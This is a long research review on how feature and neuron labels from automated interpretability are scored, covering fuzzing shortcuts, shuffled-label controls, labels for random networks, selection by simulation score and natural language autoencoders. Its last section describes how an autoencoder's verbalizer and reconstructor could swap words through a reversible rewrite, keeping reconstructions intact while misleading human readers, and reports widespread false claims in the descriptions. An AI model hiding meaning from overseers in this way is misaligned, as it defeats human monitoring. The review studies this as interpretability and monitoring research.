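An older result shows that a language model can use an explanation that contains information it could not have guessed. *ALMANACS* had GPT-4 predict two language models' answers to yes-or-no questions, and none of four explanation methods reliably improved its predictions. A further test replaced the language models with an artificial one that gave each of five phrases in a question a score, multiplied the scores by weights and added them up. The weights were drawn at random, so GPT-4 could not guess them. Without an explanation, GPT-4's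 average error was 0.54, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and true probabilities. A rough description of which phrases mattered reduced it to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16.

### Hiding the class names

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by hiding the class names. They replaced "Surgeon" with "Class_0", so the simulator could no longer answer just by recognising a surgeon's biography. With the names hidden, explanations clearly improved the simulator's answers.

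The 2026 study found a problem with this fix when it tested a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. With the class names hidden, the baseline's explanation is in effect that "surgeon" counts in favour of Class_0, which gives no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions or where it goes wrong. The baseline's average score was within 0.002 of the score without any explanation when the class names were visible, but when they were hidden it ranked first among all the concept methods, 0.022 ahead of the SAE concepts and 0.138 ahead of no explanation. The simulator had used the explanation to translate the anonymous classes back into familiar ones. Banning the class names from explanations wouldn't solve this, because a synonym or a list of surgical terms would give the same information.

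The baseline resembles a familiar but inaccurate feature label. The simulator uses the word "surgeon", since its score drops without the word, but only to select which of its existing expectations to apply. The score is high because the classifier's behaviour mostly fits those expectations.

### Rules that ignore the label

Chen first asked how well one can score on tests of feature labels without a label or a language model. That score depends on how the tester builds the test items.

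Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs show how this can happen. Each run has 25 excerpts, some of which activate the feature. The software marks the active tokens in those excerpts and random tokens in the rest. In each inactive excerpt, it marks the same number of tokens, which is the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up. The active excerpts often have a different number of marks. In one run, every inactive excerpt had two marks and every active excerpt had one, so counting the marks gave the right answer on all 25.

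The position of the marks is also informative, because the stored excerpts for GPT-2 small are mostly 17 tokens long and have the feature's highest activation in the middle. The middle token of an active excerpt is therefore usually marked. A simulation rule can also use this layout by predicting activity at the middle token and nowhere else. The last row of the table shows the five-top-texts rule from earlier for comparison.

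| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Yes if the number of marks differs from that of inactive excerpts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Yes if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Yes if the marks form one unbroken run | 0.924 | 0.838 |
| Simulation, 17-token excerpts | Activity at the middle token only | 0.720 | 0.478 |
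| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Activity in the first five texts only | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and the simulation scores are correlations. In the fuzzing rows, the model's score is the average over the language-model scorers whose answers Neuronpedia stores. Almost all of those answers come from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B. In the simulation rows, the model is first Jev, a commercial model described below, and then GPT-4.

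The first rule relies on outside information, the number of marks in the inactive excerpts. Chen also tried a version without this information, which answers yes if an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked excerpt in its run. It scored 0.905. Chen then fixed the rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The middle-token rule generalizes less well. On a small set of Gemma features with 127-token excerpts, where the highest activation can be anywhere, it scored only 0.552.

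A simple rule can beat a language model even if the model doesn't follow the rule. To look for signs that models did follow it, Chen examined active excerpts whose middle token was unmarked. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted these 24 percentage points less often than the same features' other active excerpts, so it may have relied partly on position. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was about 4 points and could be due to chance.

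Chen tested this more directly by giving each inactive excerpt the marks of an active one, which removed the cues and lowered the scores of the counting and middle-token rules to 0.499 and 0.494. Llama-3.1-70B, run again on both versions, scored 0.861 with the original marks and changed by only 0.001 without the cues, so its score, at least, had not come from the marks. The provider had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash by then, so Chen used Gemma-3-27B instead, which scored slightly higher without the cues.

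Training on such items is riskier. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature, given the excerpt and the label. It reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same network trained without labels reached 0.438, which is 83 percent of that correlation. On texts without the position cue, the correlation for the network trained with labels fell to 0.193.

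### Scoring with another feature's label

To test whether a simulator uses the label, Chen needed texts in which a token's position does not help predict the feature's activation. For each of 49 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Chen cut five 64-token windows around places where the feature was active, putting the activation at a random position in each window, and added five random windows. On these texts, the middle-token rule had an average correlation of 0.003 with the true activations. The best single position for all 49 features, chosen with hindsight, reached only 0.015.

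The main simulator was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev is a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each answer the user lists instead of writing text. Chen had Jev rate how well each token fitted the label on a ten-level scale, and used the expected level as the predicted activation. The second simulator was Llama-3.1-8B, with a prompt like the one from 2023. Each simulator scored every feature twice, once with the feature's own label and once with another feature's label. Chen also ran Jev on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release.

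| Simulator | Features | Right label | Another feature's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 49 SAE features, GPT-2 small | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 SAE features, GPT-2 small | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | 400 neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.197 | 0.017 |

With the wrong label, Jev kept about 4 percent of its score on the SAE features, and Llama kept about 10 percent. The right label scored higher than the wrong one for 46 of the 49 features with Jev and for 41 with Llama.

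Most of Jev's score on the SAE features also depends on more than the general topic of a text. Of the 0.331 correlation, Chen attributes 0.285 to finding the right tokens within a text and 0.045 to predicting which texts have higher activations overall. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev beat GPT-4's published simulations by 0.037, but about three quarters of that lead came from predicting which texts have higher activations overall.

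Some simulators fail the shuffled-label control. Chen ran two open models from the Laya family, of the same type as Jev, on the GPT-2 XL neurons. With the right labels, their average scores were 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled labels. The control can therefore detect a simulator that doesn't use the labels.

The control has a weakness, because a wrong label may make a simulator score worse than it would with no label. With shuffled labels, Chen's small trained network kept 31 percent of its score, or about 0.16, but the version trained without labels reached 0.438 on the same excerpts. A low score with shuffled labels therefore doesn't prove that label-free cues are absent, and Chen recommends reporting the best label-free rule beside every score. On the random-position windows, the position rules also scored near zero, which makes the result for Jev more convincing. Paulo and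 colleagues build a neutral comparison into one of their methods, surprisal scoring, which measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a text when given the feature's label instead of a fixed placeholder.

Chen's evidence is narrow in other ways. It relies mainly on one scorer, whose architecture and training data are secret. That scorer might have been trained on OpenAI's published neuron data, though not on the new activations for the 49 features. Those features all come from one SAE on a small, old model. Chen also tested no current closed language model as a simulator.

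Chen also didn't find that the construction cues change how features rank. Across the 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the middle-token rule's scores and 0.732 with Jev's own scores on the random-position windows. By a criterion set in advance, this counted as no demonstrated harm. The result is only weak reassurance, because Chen could not establish that the test would detect a real reordering. When Chen planted an artificial position cue, it raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so there was little reordering for the test to detect.

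### Why the two studies differ

The simulators in both studies had plenty of expectations about text, but only those in the classifier study could identify which ones to apply, because they were given the class names. A model that has to choose between "dentist" and "surgeon" for a biography can infer what the classifier is for and do the same job itself. A feature has no such public purpose. One sentence in a court report may activate dozens of features, such as one for the word "appeal", one for a date and one for formal prose. Without the label, the simulator has no basis for choosing which of them to predict.

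A little algebra makes the comparison precise. Let $g(x)$ be the simulator's average prediction for a text $x$ over the labels of many features, and let $u(x,e)$ be the change that a particular label $e$ makes, so that $s(x,e)=g(x)+u(x,e)$. Correlation is covariance divided by the spread of the two quantities, and the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}\big(a,\,s(\cdot,e)\big)=\mathrm{cov}(a,\,g)+\mathrm{cov}\big(a,\,u(\cdot,e)\big).$$

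If the tester draws wrong labels at random from the same collection, the second part averages to zero and only $\mathrm{cov}(a,g)$ remains. This is the credit the simulator would earn regardless of the label. Chen's results indicate that it is small for features. In the classifier study, its counterpart, the credit earned without any explanation, was large when the class names were visible.

Class names thus identify what the simulator should predict for a classifier, much as a label does for a feature. On this view, Chen's shuffled labels correspond better to the experiments with hidden class names, where the simulator also needed a hint to use its prior knowledge. In those experiments, the single word "surgeon" was a very effective hint, although it contained no explanation of the classifier.

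### False labels that pass the control

Shuffling the labels rules out a score that the simulator would have earned without the feature's own label. It does not rule out a score that comes from a familiar label for the wrong concept, because that credit is part of $\mathrm{cov}(a,u(\cdot,e))$. For example, "dialogue" is a false label for the feature that follows opening quotation marks, but it would pass. It scored about 0.70 on the 20 example texts, and a label such as "names of months" would probably score close to zero on them. The large gap would show only that the simulator had used the label "dialogue" to make its predictions.

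A stricter score gives credit only for finding the right tokens within a text. The label "dialogue" would lose points because it applies to every word of a conversation, while the feature fires only at the start of a quotation. But the explainer could have written "the first word a character speaks". That label picks out exactly the right tokens in a novel that uses quotation marks, but it is as wrong as "dialogue" about song titles and court rulings.

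A harder version of the control would take labels from features that are active on similar texts. A randomly chosen label usually describes something unrelated, so the feature's own label easily outscores it. If "the first word a character speaks" came from one of these similar features and scored as well as the feature's own label, the tester would know that the test texts could not distinguish the two labels. This works only if one of the similar features has a suitable label.

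The simulator may also replace an accurate label with a familiar idea. Jev has shown a similar tendency in other tasks. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave Jev 1,200 decisions between two options, each with a short name and a written definition. They then swapped the definitions, so that "yes" meant the condition was not met. A model that follows the definitions would choose the other name and keep its decision. Jev's decision changed in 32.5 percent of cases when the names were "yes" and "no", and in 2.1 percent when they were "0" and "1".

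*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports a similar effect in open models of this type. One Laya model classified texts with about 85 percent accuracy with or without definitions of the options, although it reached about 80 percent from the definitions alone. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the option names from the model's input.

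Neither experiment involved feature labels, and Chen's prompts did not use the label as the name of an option, so the same thing may not happen in simulation. But if it does, a simulator could read "dialogue introduced by quotation marks" and predict as if the label were "dialogue". Its predictions would still be far better than with a shuffled label, so that control would not reveal that the simulator had ignored the qualification. A tester could check for this by deleting "introduced by quotation marks" and seeing whether the predictions change.

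## Can a label score well and still miss what the feature computes?

A label may correctly describe the texts that activate a feature but not how the subject model produces the activation or what the activation then does. For a feature that is active on opening quotation marks, the input pattern is where the feature is active and how strongly, and the mechanism is the calculation that produces the activation. The model could recognise the curly opening mark, or it could track whether a quotation is already open, which it has to do for straight marks because they look the same at both ends. The feature's effect is the change it makes to the model's output, such as a higher probability of a capital letter.

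Simulation scoring tests only the input pattern, so two features with the same activations on the test texts get the same score from the same label. In texts that use curly marks, the label "opening quotation marks" would score equally well whichever mechanism the feature used to detect them. The scores would also match if one feature belonged to a trained model and the other to a network with random weights. Detection and fuzzing have the same limitation, but ablation scoring measures the feature's effect.

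### Sentences that a label should and should not cover

In 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited GPT-4's neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, testing both which inputs activate the neurons and what effects the neurons have. They randomly chose 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Those roughly 1,700 labels were the top 0.6 percent of the labels OpenAI had released. They took each label to mean that the neuron has a positive activation on every string that fits the label and on no others.

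The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron fired. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

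On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the sentences its label covered (precision), and the label covered 50 percent of the strings that made the neuron fire (recall). The combined F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. The labels therefore contained information about the neurons, but far less than one would expect from their simulation scores. The neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about a music class on Wednesday and to one about Philadelphia that mentioned no day, but not to one about grocery shopping on Thursday. Another neuron, labeled as responding to reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" in one sentence but not to "herself" in another.

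Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can score so well. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for half the strings it covers. The simulation test uses five top texts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. The label loses points only if a random text contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts do, the probability of this is

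$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p .$$

With one such text in every thousand, the label would get a perfect score about 99.5 percent of the time.

One would expect these errors if the explainer and simulator shared a familiar category. An explainer shown a few weekdays writes "days of the week", and a simulator given this label predicts activity on all seven. However, an explainer with only five excerpts could overgeneralise this way whichever model simulated the label, so the errors don't show that the shared category raised the scores.

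The test may also make the labels look worse than they are. It counts any activation above zero as firing, so a label based on a neuron's strongest responses loses recall for every weak response it leaves out. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was only −0.1 across the 300 neurons, but all of them had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so we can infer little from it about whether a label that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

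Perhaps groups of neurons represent some of these concepts. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict which strings fit a label. With one neuron, the probe reached an F1 of 0.60 for the labeled neuron and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, it reached 0.73 for those with the most similar labels and 0.69 for random ones. The groups represented the concepts better than single neurons, but choosing 16 neurons by their labels was almost no better than choosing them at random.

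### Changing the neuron

Huang and colleagues tested effects by transferring activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's activation, and then ran the 2023 prompt with the neuron set to that value. If the neuron carries the year, the model should complete the 2023 prompt with 2001.

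They did this with groups of neurons whose labels concerned numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. These four categories cover about 80,000 labels, or 27 percent of the release. The tasks included converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they selected between 1 and 100 percent of the neurons and counted how often the output changed as predicted.

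On most tasks, neurons selected by GPT-4's labels did about as well as randomly selected ones. Neurons selected by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons selected by a method that ignored labels and looked for high activations on the relevant words and low activations on others. This method had an advantage because it used activations from the test prompts themselves, but its success still shows that the network contained neurons with the right effect and that selecting by label missed them.

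Even the successful selections involved hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. A label could therefore correctly describe the inputs that activate a neuron and still fail this test, because one neuron has too little influence.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested labels by steering, or artificially raising a feature's activation and observing what the model writes. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature did not capture these effects well. Labels based on the tokens that became more likely when the feature was raised did better, and combining the two kinds gave the best results on both input and output tests.

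Some features also have an effect on the output that is much simpler than their input pattern. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple interpretation in terms of its inputs. An explainer would have to approximate all the computation before the feature to describe when it is active, but the pattern in the output is easy to see.

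### Features of untrained networks

If a high score were evidence of learned computation, labels for an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with the Pythia language models, using five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

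- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was at the very start, before any training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- the same kind of random model, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output;
- a control, which was the trained model with a new random embedding for each token every time it occurred.

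In the random models, each word still has a fixed embedding, but in the control, the model's input does not consistently identify the word.

Llama-3.1-70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing. The score was the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control was close to guessing. Heap and colleagues give individual scores for 16 randomly sampled features from four of the versions, two from each of eight layers. The average scores are below, along with the average entropy, which is higher when a feature's activity is spread over a wider range of tokens.

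| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With so few features, the small differences between the first three scores mean nothing, but the difference from the control is clear.

In the smallest models, however, labels for random networks scored lower than labels for trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

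Random networks can produce features that are easy to label because they preserve information about words. Suppose that an embedding is $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zeros that records properties of the word, $D$ turns it into a shorter list and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon .$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse list $z$ is still there for an SAE to find. A transformer does much more than multiply by one matrix, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this sparse structure or add to it.

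The entropy figures fit this account. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many tokens, yet their labels still scored well. Training had clearly produced different features, but the average label score did not reflect the difference.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores on a randomly initialised network, this time with detection and GPT-2. It proposes an additional test: train the SAE several times from different random starting points and check whether the same feature reappears. The random network's features did not reappear. The test doesn't use labels, so an explainer's expectations cannot affect it, but it also cannot show whether a stable feature's label is correct.

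### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained subject model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction each feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them.

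For each SAE, GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features, using up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated each one. A separate copy of the model then scored each label by detection, using it to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of them did. The predictions were 90 percent accurate on average for a fully trained SAE, and 88 percent accurate when each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

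This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label score depends on when a feature is active, and the encoder, which determines this, was still free to learn. The decoder wasn't very random either. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of closely matching a given feature. This is correct if a close match means a similarity of 0.8, but the decoder can still move a long way towards the feature.

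The version with a random, fixed encoder is more relevant to label scoring, and its labels did much worse. Only about 30 percent of its features had labels that scored above 0.7. Those high scores are still informative, because nobody had trained the encoder to find anything. But the subject model was trained, so even a random combination of its activity could follow a meaningful concept. This experiment therefore tests whether the SAE has learned good features, unlike the Pythia experiment, which tests whether the subject model has.

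Tests of effects had the same weakness. On a task that edits one fact about a city while leaving others unchanged, the SAE with the nearly random decoder scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained one. Testing the output is therefore not enough without a random baseline too.

### Word identity or shared expectations?

The random-network results show that a label can score high even when the feature reflects no learned computation. That doesn't mean expectations shared by the explainer and scorer caused the score. For example, one feature of a fully random Pythia model has a label that identifies the word "vegetables" and scores 0.960. All five example texts contain that word, so the label seems to be true, and a person would make the same predictions from it.

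The control is also evidence that shared expectations alone don't produce high scores. Llama wrote and scored those labels too, with the same expectations, but did no better than guessing. Doing better required a real regularity in the activations, which the random networks had because they preserved word identity.

Expectations may have played a larger part in the score of another label, for a feature of a random model with trained embeddings. The label begins "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", and it scores 0.917. All five example texts contain the word "hand", but three use it in the phrase "on the other hand". The feature probably responds to the word itself, while the explainer described the word's usual meaning. The scorer may have relied on the same association, or it may have matched the word "hand" in the label and disregarded the rest. In either case,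 the mistaken meaning did little to lower the score.

Another label, for polite expressions of gratitude, scores 0.946, although the five texts for its feature share only the letters "cou", as in "couple". Such examples need caution, because five texts may not show everything a feature responds to.

To separate the two causes, a tester could first list the words that activated the feature in the explainer's texts, then score a simple rule that predicts activity only on those words. If the rule scored as well as the language model, shared expectations would not be needed to explain the score.

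The tester could then score two groups of labels with the explainer's own model and with a different model that is equally good at following labels. One group would contain labels that name a word, such as "the word *hand*", and the other would contain labels that name a concept, such as "body parts", for features that really respond to a word. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta=\big(r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}\big)_{\text{concept}}-\big(r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}\big)_{\text{word}},$$

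where $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average score with the explainer's model and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average with the other model. If only word identity matters, $\Delta$ should be close to zero. If expectations peculiar to the explainer's model raise the scores of false concept labels, it should be positive. A value of zero would still leave room for expectations that both models learned from human writing. Neither Heap's nor Korznikov's team ran this comparison, since each used one model in both roles.

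### How top examples favour a tidy concept

Labels usually come from the inputs with the highest activations, which account for little of a neuron's total effect in the image classifier ResNet-50. To measure this, Oikarinen and Weng set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Loss measures how much probability the classifier gives to wrong answers. Averaged over all the neurons, the results were:

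| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2 percent contributes about 7.6 times as much to the effect as an average image, but there are so few of them that 98.5 percent of the effect comes from the other images.

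Selecting only the images that activate a neuron most can also make it seem to have one meaning. A simplified version of the neuron that responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs illustrates this with invented numbers. Dogs make up 90 percent of the images that activate it, with an average activation of 5. Snow makes up the other 10 percent, with an average of 8. Both sets of activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Half the snow images have activations above 8, but only about 0.13 percent of the dog images do, so about 98 percent of the images above 8 show snow. If the neuron's effect is proportional to its activation, however, 85 percent of the effect comes from dogs.

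An explainer shown five images with activations above 8 will very probably see only snow, so "snow" is the natural label, and test images from the same range will support it. Selecting only these images removes the evidence for a second meaning, and the explainer's expectations then favour the simplest familiar concept that fits the images it sees. Another neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined doesn't have this problem. It responds to birds across most of its range, though to different kinds at different levels, so "birds" would be a reasonable label.

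The 1.5 percent figure does not apply directly to SAE features. Setting a feature to zero has no effect where it is already zero, and an SAE feature is zero on almost every token. If a feature is active on only 0.01 percent of tokens, the top 0.2 percent of tokens includes all of its activations and therefore the whole effect. A comparable test for such a feature would measure how much of its effect comes from its weaker activations.

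### Uses that need only the input pattern

One reply is that people often just want to know which texts activate a feature. A label can be useful for that even if the mechanism is unknown or the feature comes from a random network.

This is a good reply when the label is used for search. A researcher looking for medical features can search the labels and read the activating texts of the results. A wrong label wastes some of their time, and with a missing one they overlook a feature they might have found another way, but neither leads directly to a false conclusion about the model.

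The reply is weaker for monitoring, where the label tells a person what an activation means. If an alert appears whenever a neuron fires, the person needs to know how often the label is right when that happens. For the 300 neurons that Huang and colleagues tested, the label covered only half the strings that made the neuron fire. Someone who wants to catch every mention of a concept needs the neuron to fire whenever the concept appears, which it did 64 percent of the time. Better features and labels could improve both figures, and neither requires knowledge of the mechanism, but a tester has to measure them separately from the simulation score.

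The result of steering or editing a model depends on the feature's effect, so a label that describes the feature's inputs is only a first guess at the result.

The mechanism matters most when predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar text. A feature that only recognises curly opening marks will not fire on straight ones, whereas a feature that tracks open quotations will. Someone who has only the label "opening quotation marks" and test texts in which all the marks are curly cannot tell whether the feature will fire on straight marks.

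## What happens when the writer and reader of an explanation are copies or are trained together?

In ordinary simulation scoring, the explainer and simulator may be the same model, but nobody trains either one on the other's output. Two newer methods link the writer and reader more closely. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained a simulator on an explainer's labels, used it to choose the best labels, and then trained a new explainer on them. Anthropic trained two copies of a subject model together, one to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to rebuild the activity from those words. If shared expectations can raise a score, the effect should be largest with methods like these.

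### Choosing labels by their simulation scores

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues labeled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for Transluce. For each neuron in a training sample, GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidate labels from the neuron's top texts. A simulator scored every candidate on 20 other high-activation texts and five random ones. The team then trained GPT-4o mini on the highest-scoring labels, had it write 25 new candidates for every neuron, and published the one that scored highest.

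Choi and colleagues' simulator was a fine-tuned copy of the subject model. They trained a first version on randomly chosen candidate labels and the neurons' true activations. They then used this version to pick the best labels for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those labels.

Selecting among candidate labels by score clearly produces better labels. For example, one neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". Four of its five sample candidates, including one about "technical information", did not describe this pattern and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The candidate that listed the fragments scored 0.86.

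But selection also favours anything else that raises the score. Let $T$ be the score a label would get from a person's predictions, and let $Q$ be the amount the simulator's quirks add or subtract, so that the measured score is $T+Q$. Suppose five labels all have $T=0.50$, with $Q$ values of −0.06, −0.03, 0, 0.03 and 0.06. The label selected scores 0.56, although it is no better than the other four.

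When the labels differ in quality, the winner owes its lead partly to quality and partly to quirks. Suppose $T$ averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, $Q$ averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 25 draws lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 0.60. The quirks' share of that is

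$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\text{best of 25}]\approx 1.97\times\frac{0.06^2}{\sqrt{0.08^2+0.06^2}}\approx 0.07 .$$

The winning label's true quality is about 0.53, which is much better than the average label's but lower than its own score. With three candidates instead of 25, quirks would add only about 0.03 to the winner's score, so trying more labels inflates a method's score more.

Testing labels on new texts doesn't remove this bonus if the same simulator scores them. Choi and colleagues rescored the winning labels of 100 neurons on new texts, and the average score changed by only 0.04, so the winners had not depended much on luck with the first set of texts. But this test can't detect a quirk that raises the score on both sets.

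A comparison with human labels comes closer to testing for quirks. An expert labeled 100 neurons using the same kind of evidence as the explainer. The expert could revise each label after seeing its simulation score, and tried about three labels per neuron. Choi and colleagues then scored the expert's and the explainer's labels on new texts, using their own simulator and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted but did not fine-tune.

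| Simulator | Automated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated labels' lead shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores fall too, so the lead is about the same in proportion to them. Quirks from fine-tuning therefore explain little of the lead. Quirks common to Llama models could still contribute. The expert also revised labels to suit the simulator, so the human labels do not purely reflect what people find informative.

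Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between labels and activations that people could not follow. Starting from a copy of the subject model may add to this risk, because the simulator computes similar internal activity when it reads a test text. They suggest training future simulators on people's predictions.

### Natural language autoencoders

Transluce chose among finished labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Anthropic, May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained the writer and reader on their joint success. Their method describes an activation vector, the full list of numbers that one layer of the subject model produces at one token, rather than labeling features one at a time.

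Both parts start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer writes the description, and the reconstructor reads it. One round of training works as follows:

1. The subject model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation vector $h$ at one token.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one token, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
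3. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing $h$ or the original text, and produces an estimate $\hat h$.
4. The squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so that descriptions leading to smaller errors become more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

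$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Plain copies of the subject model produced nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and wrote what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activation vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the summaries. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. It also built a third model's expectations into the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

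Nothing in the reconstruction error requires a description to be true, or even readable. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. Let $V$ be the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ any reversible rule for rewriting texts, such as exchanging the words "French" and "German" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

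$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V .$$

Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person who reads the description now gets the wrong language. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out. The proof doesn't show that training leads to such a rule, and the warm start and the penalty for moving far from it push the verbalizer towards ordinary English.

### Accurate reconstructions from false claims

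The descriptions read as English, but many of their claims about the text are false. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's themes were right more often than claims about its details, and that most false claims were related to the subject.

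*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some of these claims may still be right about the activation vector, such as claims about words that the subject model expects next. Others are plainly wrong. For example, one text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

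These descriptions are still informative. Lek and colleagues gave them to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that had no part in the training, and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. It was right 97 to 99 percent of the time. An outside reader could not do this if the descriptions' content were mostly in a private code. The performer's name suggests how a false claim can help. "Ellzell" is wrong, but a reader can infer from it that the text is giving somebody's real name, and it ends like the right one.

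The reconstructor does distinguish somewhat between true and false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but relevant claim hurt more than removing an unrelated one. Both differences were averages over noisy results, so the effect of deleting a single claim is a poor guide to whether that claim is true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered claims instead of deleting them. In descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder, only about 2 percent of the alterations made a detectable difference. Dingeto considers this a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter.

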